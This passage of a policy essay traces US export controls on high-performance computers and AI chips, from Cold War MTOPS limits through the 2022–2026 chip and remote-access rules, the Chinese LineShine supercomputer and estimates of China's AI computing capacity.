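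Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the hyperscalers entered. For AI work he is almost certainly right. To keep LineShine out of the top five on HPL, five machines would each need the equivalent of more than 56,000 H100s working together. The largest companies could probably manage this with H100s, but it is less certain with some of the newest AI chips, given the ban on emulated 64-bit arithmetic. A company could spend billions of dollars on a machine built from those chips and still rank below a much cheaper one in a government laboratory, which gives it another reason not to submit.

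## Export limits based on computer speed, from the Cold War to 2006

The United States and its allies regulated computers by speed before the TOP500 existed. During the Cold War they tried to keep fast machines out of the Soviet bloc. From 1991 the US government set a performance limit below which companies could sell computers abroad without a licence, and it raised that limit nearly a thousandfold in about ten years. Inspectors who visited exported machines could seldom tell what the buyers were using them for.

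### CoCom and the agreement with Japan

Western governments founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to restrict sales of technology to the Soviet Union and its satellites. Its members met in Paris, kept a common list of restricted goods and could block one another's sales. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, treats the poor state of Soviet-bloc technology at the end of the Cold War as a sign that CoCom had worked. This is weak evidence because planned economies had other reasons to fall behind.

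Supercomputers were fairly easy to control at the time, because few existed and American companies made almost all of them. Japan was the other main producer, and in 1984 it agreed with the United States to coordinate their sales to the rest of the world, including non-communist countries that CoCom's rules didn't cover.

CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members couldn't agree on which countries to restrict after the Cold War. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is voluntary. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods and tell one another about sales, but none can veto another's exports.

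### Rating a computer in MTOPS

From August 1991, US officials rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Commerce Department office in charge of these exports, describes the calculation. An exporter worked out how many operations each processor could complete per microsecond, adjusted for the length of the numbers, and then combined the ratings of all the processors. For one processor doing floating-point arithmetic, the formula was:

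**MTOPS = operations per microsecond × (1/3 + bits per number ÷ 96)**

The part in brackets is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers, so shorter numbers earned less credit. A 350-megahertz Pentium II, a common chip in personal computers of 1998, could complete 350 floating-point operations per microsecond on numbers of up to 80 bits:

**350 × (1/3 + 80 ÷ 96) = 408.33 MTOPS**

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, gives exactly this rating for the chip.

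Rating a computer required no test, so a company could find out whether it needed a licence before it shipped anything. But like Rpeak on the TOP500, the rating did not reflect how quickly a machine could move data or how well its software worked.

### The test of Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart

In the early 1990s the US government defined a supercomputer as any machine of 195 MTOPS or more. In September 1993 the Clinton administration announced that it would raise the threshold to 2,000, the figure industry lobbyists had asked for, according to Tech Insider's *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*. Japan objected, and the two countries settled on 1,500 in early 1994.

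The Commerce and Defense Departments then commissioned a study from Stanford University on where to set a limit. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) first asked whether a limit could work at all. Export limits made sense only if important military work depended on fast computers, if some hostile or worrying country had the skill to do that work, and if governments could control the machines. Three years later, a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), asked whether those conditions still held.

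These conditions put a floor and a ceiling on any sensible limit:

**speed that governments can no longer control < export limit < speed that important military uses need**

An export limit based on computer speed works only if it is above the speed of machines that determined buyers can get anyway (the floor) and no higher than the speed at which machines become important to control (the ceiling). A lower limit burdens sellers without stopping those buyers, while a higher one lets through the machines that matter. If the floor rises above the ceiling, no limit can meet both conditions.

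In 1995 Goodman and his colleagues found that exports of computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could no longer be controlled, and they expected the same of 7,000 MTOPS by 1997. Many American military programs ran at about 7,000 MTOPS and others at 10,000 or more, so there was still a narrow gap between the speeds that could not be controlled and the speeds these programs used.

They thought control depended on practical matters such as a machine's size and price, how many units the maker sold, whether it sold through dealers, and how easily a buyer could add processors. They estimated that a model became uncontrollable after about two years on the open market, when the first owners began replacing their machines and the makers lost track of the old ones.

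GAO accepted much of this reasoning about technology but found the evidence thin. The study gave no measurements to support calling computers uncontrollable, and its cut-offs were vague. For instance, it said tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. It also covered only American military uses, though the departments had asked about other countries' abilities too. Its principal author told GAO that the government hadn't collected the data needed to assess them.

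### Four tiers of countries

The Clinton administration nevertheless used the study to set new limits, which it announced in October 1995. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) put every country into one of four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Fastest computer a company could sell without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No limit |
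| 2 | South Korea, Brazil, Poland, South Africa | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | Virtually no sales |

The 7,000 and 10,000 figures match the floor and ceiling in the Stanford study. The 2,000 figure matches neither, and officials couldn't explain to GAO how they chose it.

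The number of computer exports the Commerce Department licensed fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Companies now had to work out for themselves whether a buyer in Russia or China was civilian, often without the intelligence the government had.

American exporters also had to keep records of every computer they sold abroad at 2,000 MTOPS or above. From January 1996 to September 1997 they sold 3,967 such machines, 77 of them to China and 19 to India. In the country figures for fiscal years 1996 and 1997, Germany received 599 machines totaling 2.6 million MTOPS, and China received 77 totaling 239,000. These records were in some ways better than the TOP500, because the law required them and they included machines whose owners would never have run Linpack. But they covered only American exports, and GAO found that some companies had named a dealer as the final user.

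### Sales to Russian weapons laboratories

In January 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, announced that his ministry had acquired American supercomputers for its nuclear weapons laboratories.

Four of them came from Silicon Graphics, a Californian computer maker. It sent the machines, worth $650,000 in total, to the Chelyabinsk-70 laboratory in September 1996 without a licence, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group. The company said it hadn't known that Chelyabinsk was a nuclear site, but a Commerce Department guide for exporters had listed the site's product line in 1995 as "development of nuclear weapons", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*. Silicon Graphics later pleaded guilty to two felony charges and paid a $1 million criminal fine. It also paid $182,000 to settle civil charges,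 some of them about exports to other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, as the export bureau is now called.

That autumn, IBM's Russian subsidiary sold 17 computers for $2.1 million with the help of two Russian companies. The computers went to another weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16. In its guilty plea, the subsidiary admitted it had reason to believe they would be used for work on nuclear explosives, according to the Acronym Institute. The penalties totaled $8.67 million (Arms Control Association, 1998), about four times the price of the computers.

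At almost the same time, the US government was turning down requests from IBM and Hewlett-Packard to sell computers to the same laboratories. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs*, one concern about IBM's proposed machine was that the Russians could speed it up to 7,000 MTOPS or more just by adding processors.

Some senators blamed the relaxed rules of 1996, and they had a reasonable case. When every fast computer sold to Russia needs a licence, officials can check the buyer. Under the new rules, they might not learn of a sale until the buyer's government announced it. But both companies broke even the relaxed rules, so enforcement also failed.

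Russia kept the IBM computers. After two years of negotiations it agreed to move 16 of them to a civilian computing centre in the same city, now called Sarov, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*. In a similar case in China, a Hong Kong distributor had sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a military research institute in Changsha, but that machine went back to the United States in November 1997.

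### Visits to exported computers

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for 1998. Companies had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and officials had ten days to object and demand a licence application. The act also required the department to check every such computer after delivery. These post-shipment verifications were usually visits by someone from the US embassy or a team from Washington.

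According to GAO's report, an inspector on one of these visits could confirm that a computer was where the seller said it was, but not how it was being used. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that hiding a computer's real use is easy, and the inspectors had received no training in computers. An expert could learn more by examining the data inside the machine, but GAO expected such an examination to be expensive and intrusive.

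In some cases, Commerce could already go further by issuing export licences that required buyers to accept short-notice inspections, reviews of the computer's logs or remote electronic monitoring. Officials told GAO that they had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They said they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did.

Access was the other problem, because China did not agree to visits until June 1998 and afterwards decided when they took place. By January 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). That figure overstates the problem, since McLoughlin and Fergusson note that the backlog included computers too slow by then to need controls. But the Commerce official who gave the figure also said that China had refused access to advanced machines with possible military uses.

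Britain, France and Germany didn't let American inspectors in either. They did the checks themselves and sent Washington the results. This works only if the inspecting government is trustworthy and wants the rules to succeed.

### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

The table gives the American limits in MTOPS. The first two are the official definitions of a supercomputer, and the others are the speeds up to which companies could sell computers to Russia, China and the rest of Tier 3 without a licence.

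| Date of rule | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1994 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500, then 12,500 from August |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The figures from 1999 onwards come from rules in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, including the Bureau of Export Administration's 1999 rule, its *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) and its *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). The 2001 rule also merged Tier 2 into Tier 1, so countries such as South Korea could buy any American computer without a licence.

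For comparison with the TOP500, 1,000 MTOPS corresponded very roughly to between half a gigaflop and one gigaflop of theoretical speed. The Pentium II is near the top of that range, and chips with extra circuits for numbers with fewer bits are lower.

| List | US limit | TOP500 first place (gigaflops) | TOP500 last place (gigaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 195 MTOPS | 59.7 | 0.4 |
| June 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 35,860 | 134 |

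In 1993 the limit was well below the speed of the slowest machine on the TOP500 list. By 2002 it was close to the slowest machine's speed, so an American company could sell China a computer almost fast enough for the list without government permission. The government had raised the limit 974-fold, more than keeping pace with the leading machine, whose speed rose about 600-fold.

The government set these limits mostly in response to ordinary computers. The 2002 limit was meant to allow sales of servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. In a report to Congress, President Bush said ten companies would be selling these servers widely by early that year. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. The Commerce Department had relied on what the industry told it, without studying the market itself.

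### How clusters closed the gap

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers connected by a network to work on one problem. Clusters were a serious difficulty for the export rules because officials rated each computer as sold, so a buyer could order twenty machines below the limit and connect them later.

On paper, 17 Pentium II computers together matched the 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers in 1998. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, new desktop computers had reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS by 2004, so 16 to 32 of them would have matched the 190,000 MTOPS limit. Each of those desktops had at least thirty times the minimum speed of a "supercomputer" under the definition used until 1994.

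How much this mattered depends on how well clusters worked. The State Department thought clusters had made fast computers impossible to control. The Defense Department disagreed, finding in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster didn't give its owner the same abilities as a single high-performance machine. GAO agreed with the Defense Department, reasoning that home-made clusters were harder to run than to build and needed a lot of manual work without a manufacturer's software.

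Military computing needs had risen much more slowly than the speed of ordinary computers. GAO calculated from Defense Department data that machines of 190,000 MTOPS or less could do 98% of the department's computing work. A 2001 Energy Department report concluded that machines of just 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. By the test of Goodman and his colleagues, most military work could now be done on computers too widely available to control. Defense officials more or less confirmed this when they told GAO that they had based the 190,000 MTOPS limit on the market and on what they believed they could control, rather than on military uses.

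A limit could still protect the few programs that needed the fastest machines, but that is a much smaller aim than keeping useful computers away from foreign weapons designers.

### The case for the limits and the case against

Critics argued that the limits did little for security. The Commerce Department called the older policy "a relic of the Cold War" and argued that owning a fast computer doesn't by itself make a country better at producing weapons. American scientists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and a Cray of only 958 MTOPS was enough to design the F-22 fighter. Computer makers added that any sales they lost would go to foreign rivals, and that they would then have less money for research. In 2001 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended that the government abandon export limits based on computer speed.

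Supporters' best evidence for the limits concerned nuclear weapons. A 1998 Energy Department study found that fast computers would help China's nuclear program more than those of the other countries it examined, particularly if a treaty banned test explosions. India and Pakistan had both just tested weapons, and could use the test data to get more out of computers rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Simulations can also replace some test explosions that foreign governments would otherwise detect.

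The argument about lost sales was fairly weak for the fastest computers. Exporters applied for only 16 licences for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more in 2001, and the government approved 15 of them. GAO found in 1998 that Japan and Germany, the main foreign competitors, had similar controls, and that China, India and Russia could build only small numbers of slower machines. The critics' claim that such computers were available everywhere was premature, though the computers became more widely available each year.

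Neither side showed how much the limits had delayed any foreign weapons program. The government hadn't assessed the threat before it relaxed the rules in 1996, and GAO found the same gap in 2002, although the law by then required an assessment. GAO was right to object, but a better assessment wouldn't have made clusters easier to control, so it might have led officials to abandon the limit sooner rather than keep it low.

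### Adjusted peak performance

By the early 2000s hardly anyone defended MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) listed its faults. Cheap processors had gained circuits for arithmetic on short numbers, used mainly for sound and video, and counting this arithmetic overstated their performance on scientific work by up to a factor of two. The formula also rated large groups of these processors too highly compared with vector supercomputers, which the government considered more important for national security. Exporters sometimes needed a manufacturer's secret design details to calculate a computer's MTOPS.

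The Wassenaar countries agreed on a replacement in December 2005, and the United States adopted it in April 2006. Adjusted peak performance counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more:

**APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + ... + (Wₙ × Rₙ)**

R is a processor's theoretical 64-bit speed in teraflops. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other, which roughly reflects the share of its theoretical speed that each type achieved on real programs. The result is in "weighted teraflops" (WT). Companies needed a licence to sell machines above 0.75 WT to countries such as China, or about 0.83 teraflops for a vector machine and 2.5 for any other.

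The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) works through several examples. One processor of a Cray XT3 has a theoretical speed of 0.0052 teraflops, so a machine with 1,024 of them rates:

**0.3 × 0.0052 × 1,024 = 1.6 WT**

A processor that can't do 64-bit arithmetic counts as zero, however fast it is otherwise. This made sense when the main concern was scientific simulation, but an AI regulator would want nearly the opposite, since AI training mostly uses numbers with fewer bits.

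Under the new formula, an exporter counted only the fastest computer in a cluster connected by an ordinary network such as Ethernet. If a manufacturer's proprietary network connected the processors, the exporter counted all of them. The guide's example of an Ethernet cluster rates 0.00624 WT regardless of how many computers it has.

Two systems with the same Linpack speed could have very different ratings. On the June 2007 TOP500, a Cray XT3 at a US Army research centre ranked 405th and an Ethernet cluster at a Spanish financial institution ranked 406th, both with 4.59 teraflops on Linpack. The XT3 rates 1.66 WT, more than twice the limit. The cluster had a higher theoretical speed, but if each of its computers had four processor cores, like those in the guide's example, it rates 0.014 WT, about a fiftieth of the limit.

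Officials adopted this rule partly because they couldn't stop anyone from buying ordinary servers and network cables. When the Bureau of Industry and Security explained why it chose 0.75 WT, it cited the Chinese clusters on the TOP500 as evidence that China already had that much computing capacity. By submitting their machines to the list, Chinese operators had helped persuade the US government to relax its limits.

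## Controls on chips and on Chinese supercomputing centres since 2015

By 2006 the US government had largely given up trying to keep ordinary servers out of China, and its next controls were narrower. In 2015 it stopped Intel from supplying chips for China's fastest supercomputer, and from 2022 it limited the AI chips that anyone could sell to Chinese buyers. China has since returned to first place on the TOP500 with its own processors, but it still has far less AI computing power than the United States. Supporters and opponents of the controls therefore both have some evidence for their views.

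### Intel's chips and Tianhe-2

Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, led the list from June 2013 and got nearly all its speed from American chips. Each of its 16,000 nodes had two Intel Xeon processors and three Intel Xeon Phi accelerators. It reached 33.86 petaflops on HPL, out of a theoretical peak of 54.9. The centre planned to double its capacity in 2015.

In February 2015, the Commerce Department added the National University of Defense Technology, which had built Tianhe-2, and three supercomputing centres to the Entity List. The department believed that they used the Tianhe machines for work on nuclear explosives. It also refused Intel a licence to supply chips for an upgrade to Tianhe-2.

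The refusal did not change which machine ranked first. Tianhe-2 led both lists in 2015 without the upgrade. It achieved 62% of its theoretical speed on HPL, so a machine twice the size might have reached about 68 petaflops, and Sunway TaihuLight, with 93 petaflops, would still have overtaken it in June 2016.

The American refusal in February 2015 almost certainly didn't start the TaihuLight project, though it may have strengthened support for it. Chinese engineers designed TaihuLight's processors, and people often describe the machine as China's answer to the refusal. But TaihuLight entered the list only 16 months after the refusal, and it normally takes longer than that to design a processor and build 40,960 of them. An earlier Sunway machine with Chinese processors had also been on the list since 2011.

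The later history of Tianhe-2 is better evidence that US controls encouraged Chinese designs. The controls gave the Chinese military university that built it a strong reason to develop an accelerator it would otherwise have bought. The university used its new chip, the Matrix-2000, to replace all 48,000 Xeon Phis, and the rebuilt Tianhe-2A reached 61.4 petaflops on the June 2018 list. That was close to what the Intel version might have achieved, but the controls had delayed the upgrade by about three years, and by then this speed was only enough for fourth place.

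### The Entity List additions of 2019 and 2021

In June 2019 the Commerce Department added Sugon, one of the main suppliers of Chinese machines on the TOP500, to its Entity List, along with a computing institute in Wuxi and several companies linked to the chip designer Hygon. Sugon had been using Hygon's processors, which were based on designs licensed from AMD, in a prototype for an exascale computer. After the listing, Hygon could keep working with the older AMD design but had no access to newer ones.

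This had no immediate effect on the ranking, because most of China's entries were ordinary company clusters from several manufacturers. China's number of systems reached its record of 228 five months later.

In April 2021 the US Commerce Department added the supercomputing centres in Wuxi, Shenzhen, Jinan and Zhengzhou to its Entity List, along with three chip designers, including Phytium and Sunway Microelectronics. If the anonymous account of OceanLight and Tianhe-3 is right, both machines had already run the HPL benchmark the month before, so the listing came too late to stop them. It could still hinder later machines, since Phytium relied on TSMC in Taiwan to make its processors. The most visible effect on the TOP500 was probably indirect, through China's decision to stop submitting new machines.

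### The 2022 definition of a supercomputer

In October 2022 the department went from restricting named organisations to restricting whole categories of hardware. Its new rule defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical speed of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). American companies needed a licence to supply parts for such a machine in China, and so did foreign manufacturers, such as TSMC, that used American technology to make the parts.

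The volume limit keeps a collection of scattered servers from counting as one supercomputer. If the racks are 6.5 feet high, 41,600 cubic feet corresponds to about 595 square metres of floor. TaihuLight occupies slightly more, 605 square metres according to Dongarra, but it still meets the definition because the part that fits within the limit has a theoretical speed of about 123 petaflops.

Only seven machines on the June 2022 TOP500 had a theoretical speed of 100 petaflops or more. But the definition also covers AI clusters of a size that soon became ordinary. An H100 is rated at 67 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic, so about 1,500 of them reach 100 petaflops, and Colossus had more than 130 times that many chips.

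The same rule restricted the sale of equipment for making advanced processors and memory. This may matter more in the long run than any limit on finished chips, because it affects how many chips China can make for itself.

### Chip limits and the chips Nvidia designed around them

For AI chips, the department used a score that it later named total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number**

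Nvidia's A100, for example, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. A chip that doubles its speed when the numbers are half as long gets the same score at both lengths. The formula therefore fully counts AI chips' speed with short numbers, whereas the 2006 formula for computers counted only arithmetic on 64 bits or more.

The 2022 rule required a licence for chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses Epoch AI's data to count how many of each chip Chinese customers bought legally:

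| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Main period of legal sales to China | Chips bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | after October 2023, to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

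The 2022 rule largely failed to limit China's total AI capacity in its first year. During that year, Chinese customers legally bought about two and a half times as much Nvidia capacity as in the two years before the rule. Slower links between chips make it harder to train a model on many chips at once, but they don't prevent it.

The department closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test. It also set lower limits for chips with high performance for their area, so that sellers couldn't avoid the rule by dividing a large chip into smaller ones. The department extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' operations abroad and to dozens of other countries.

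Nvidia then designed the H20 to score just under 2,400, another of the new limits. It has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but can read its memory very quickly, which suits it to answering users' questions with a finished model. ChinaTalk argues that it may be better at this than an H100. The H20's total of 224,000 H100-equivalents therefore understates what it added to China's ability to run models, though it is a fairer guide to what it added for training.

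In April 2025 the US government began to require licences for the H20 too. It had already restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits next to the processor in most AI chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers for AI chip exports, much as the 1996 rule had done for computers. Close allies could have bought chips freely, most other countries would have had a limited allowance, and China would have remained under strict controls. The rule would also have required licences to export the trained parameters of some AI models.

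Companies and allied governments objected to the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but didn't formally repeal most of it until November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. For 18 months, companies couldn't be sure which parts still applied. Some of the rule had restated older guidance, and the government has kept the provision that extends American jurisdiction over advanced chips worldwide.

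None of the chip rules since 2022 has had a clear effect on China's place in the TOP500. China had almost stopped submitting new systems by mid-2023, so a shortage of imported chips would hardly have shown up in the rankings.

### Direct sales to China in December 2026

The United States now considers applications to sell some fairly powerful chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Under a January 2026 rule, officials review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse, as before. Trump said he and Xi Jinping had not discussed Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips when they met in October 2025.

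Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the department approved about 879,000, roughly a quarter. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) published these figures on 19 November. About 272,000 of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as having links to the Chinese military, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US official, said these companies received over 30% of the chips "sent to China", but the figures count approved chips, not shipments.

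Far fewer chips have arrived. A Commerce Department official told Congress in July that there had been "very few" shipments, and several large Chinese internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

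The Chinese government has also restricted imports of the H200 to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 of the chips were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. If an H200 costs around $30,000, those chips would cost $18 billion, but Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion would account for only about 80,000. Either Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of the stored chips as sales to China, or the Hong Kong figure is too high.

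### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to import. The Commerce Department decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies such as Megaspeed International built data centers in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

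A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this business. A company now needs a licence to supply chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo come under the same rule. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, either at one data center or across several that work as a linked system. At 15,800 per chip, that corresponds to about 760 H100s:

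**12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 759**

In 100 days at 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. The same calculation for Colossus gave 7 × 10^26, about 270 times as many. A Chinese developer could therefore still rent enough chips for a modest training run without its supplier needing a licence. It might also try renting in several unlinked data centers. Morrison Foerster singles out how the rule adds up capacity as a point companies should comment on.

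Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer's parent company is American. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have TSMC make their chips. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, so most of the effect on rented capacity won't be visible before February 2027.

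BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export bureau, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. This was unusual, and McGuire took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pressed for action, said that no further limits were needed on selling older Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The United States has become more willing to let Chinese companies buy somewhat older chips, while trying to stop them from renting the newest ones abroad.

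### LineShine

LineShine is the clearest example of the controls on supercomputers failing. The National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, which has been on the Entity List since 2021, built it with the company Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center and other partners. Dongarra reports that work on the hardware began in 2023, after the United States had defined which supercomputers it wanted to keep China from building.

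The machine's theoretical speed is about 2.7 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic and 5.4 in 32-bit, 27 times the 2022 limit in both formats. It occupies about 333 square metres. Each of its roughly 90 cabinets has a theoretical speed of 30.9 petaflops, so four cabinets would meet the American definition of a supercomputer.

LineShine is also better balanced than TaihuLight, China's previous record holder. It is 24 times as fast on HPL but about 59 times as fast on HPCG. Scientists have used LineShine to simulate the air around an entire aircraft and turbulence near a wall. Airflow simulations also matter in weapons design, so the controls on supercomputers were supposed to limit this sort of capability.

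Its processors would be too powerful for an American company to sell to China without a licence. Each can perform about 960 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 7,700. That is well above the licensing threshold of 4,800, though only half the score of an H100.

The maker of LineShine's processors and the manufacturing process remain undisclosed, but the machine's energy efficiency suggests that the process was fairly modern. LineShine performs about 52 billion operations per second for each watt on HPL, compared with 6 billion for TaihuLight and between 50 and 60 billion for El Capitan, depending on the power figure used. TSMC, which made El Capitan's chips, couldn't legally have made LineShine's without an American licence. The most likely manufacturer is therefore SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, but nobody has confirmed this publicly.

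The processors are also "home-built" only in a limited sense. They run the Armv9 instruction set, which comes from the British company Arm, and if SMIC made them, it probably used imported machines. LineShine does show that a Chinese centre could get tens of thousands of advanced processors without buying them from an American company.

### How much AI computing power China has

Two readings of this history support opposite policies. In the first, controls have pushed China to build machines and chips it would otherwise have bought, costing American companies sales and creating rivals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a version of this argument when he lobbied for looser rules, saying that American companies competing abroad would help hold back Chinese ones. In the second reading, the controls have kept China's AI capacity well below what its companies would have bought.

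LineShine supports the first reading for scientific supercomputers, but it says little about AI. By the 8-bit measure used for H100-equivalents, it is worth about 20,000 H100s. ChinaTalk estimates that China had access to about 2.8 million, from four sources:

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
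| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts worldwide, or 9% without the rented chips. Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% for Chinese companies excludes both rented and smuggled chips.

In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino started from the computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The close agreement is probably partly luck, since the first article's range is so wide, and ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten.

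A Chinese government speech, which a reader of the article pointed out, provides another partial check. It put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's figures give for chips inside China.

If nearly all the rented chips are foreign, foreign chips make up about two thirds of the 2.8 million. So China is still far from replacing American designs. The controls have also left large gaps, as rented capacity alone is more than twice what Chinese companies bought legally.

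ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could use the rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. The reader who mentioned the speech disagreed, and seems to be right. Chips in a Malaysian data center exchange most of their data with one another, so the distance to China hardly matters once the training data has arrived. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as is the division of the rented chips among many sites and customers.

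### Chinese-made chips and memory

Chinese companies have sold about 2.4 million AI chips by ChinaTalk's count. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C supply more than three quarters of the total capacity, and Alibaba's chip division is a distant second. LineShine has 45,360 processors, about 2% of the number of AI chips sold. A country can build the world's fastest scientific computer with a small fraction of the chips it would need to compete in AI.

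Chinese-designed chips together equal 904,000 H100s, less than 5% of the world's AI capacity. Some aren't entirely Chinese. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese designer after analysts found a component made by TSMC in a Huawei AI processor. Nobody outside China has thoroughly tested whether the chips perform as specified, so 904,000 could be too high even if the sales figures are right.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may limit Chinese output as much as the processors do. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it, and it is scarce even for American buyers. LineShine has about 1.5 petabytes of HBM, as much as roughly 18,000 H100s.

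Dongarra doesn't say who made LineShine's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The centre could have bought it abroad before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, so LineShine isn't evidence that China can make HBM in large quantities. Each processor has only 32 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 in an H100, plus 256 gigabytes of slower memory. A shortage of HBM could explain that design, though it also makes sense for a scientific machine.

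### China's AI capacity without the controls

The effect of the controls depends on what Chinese companies would have bought without them. In November 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and a few other restricted countries had accounted for 20–25% of its data-center revenue. The world's stock of AI chips that aren't Chinese-designed is about 19.1 million H100-equivalents. If Chinese companies had obtained 20% of these, they would have had:

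**20% × 19.1 million = 3.8 million H100-equivalents**

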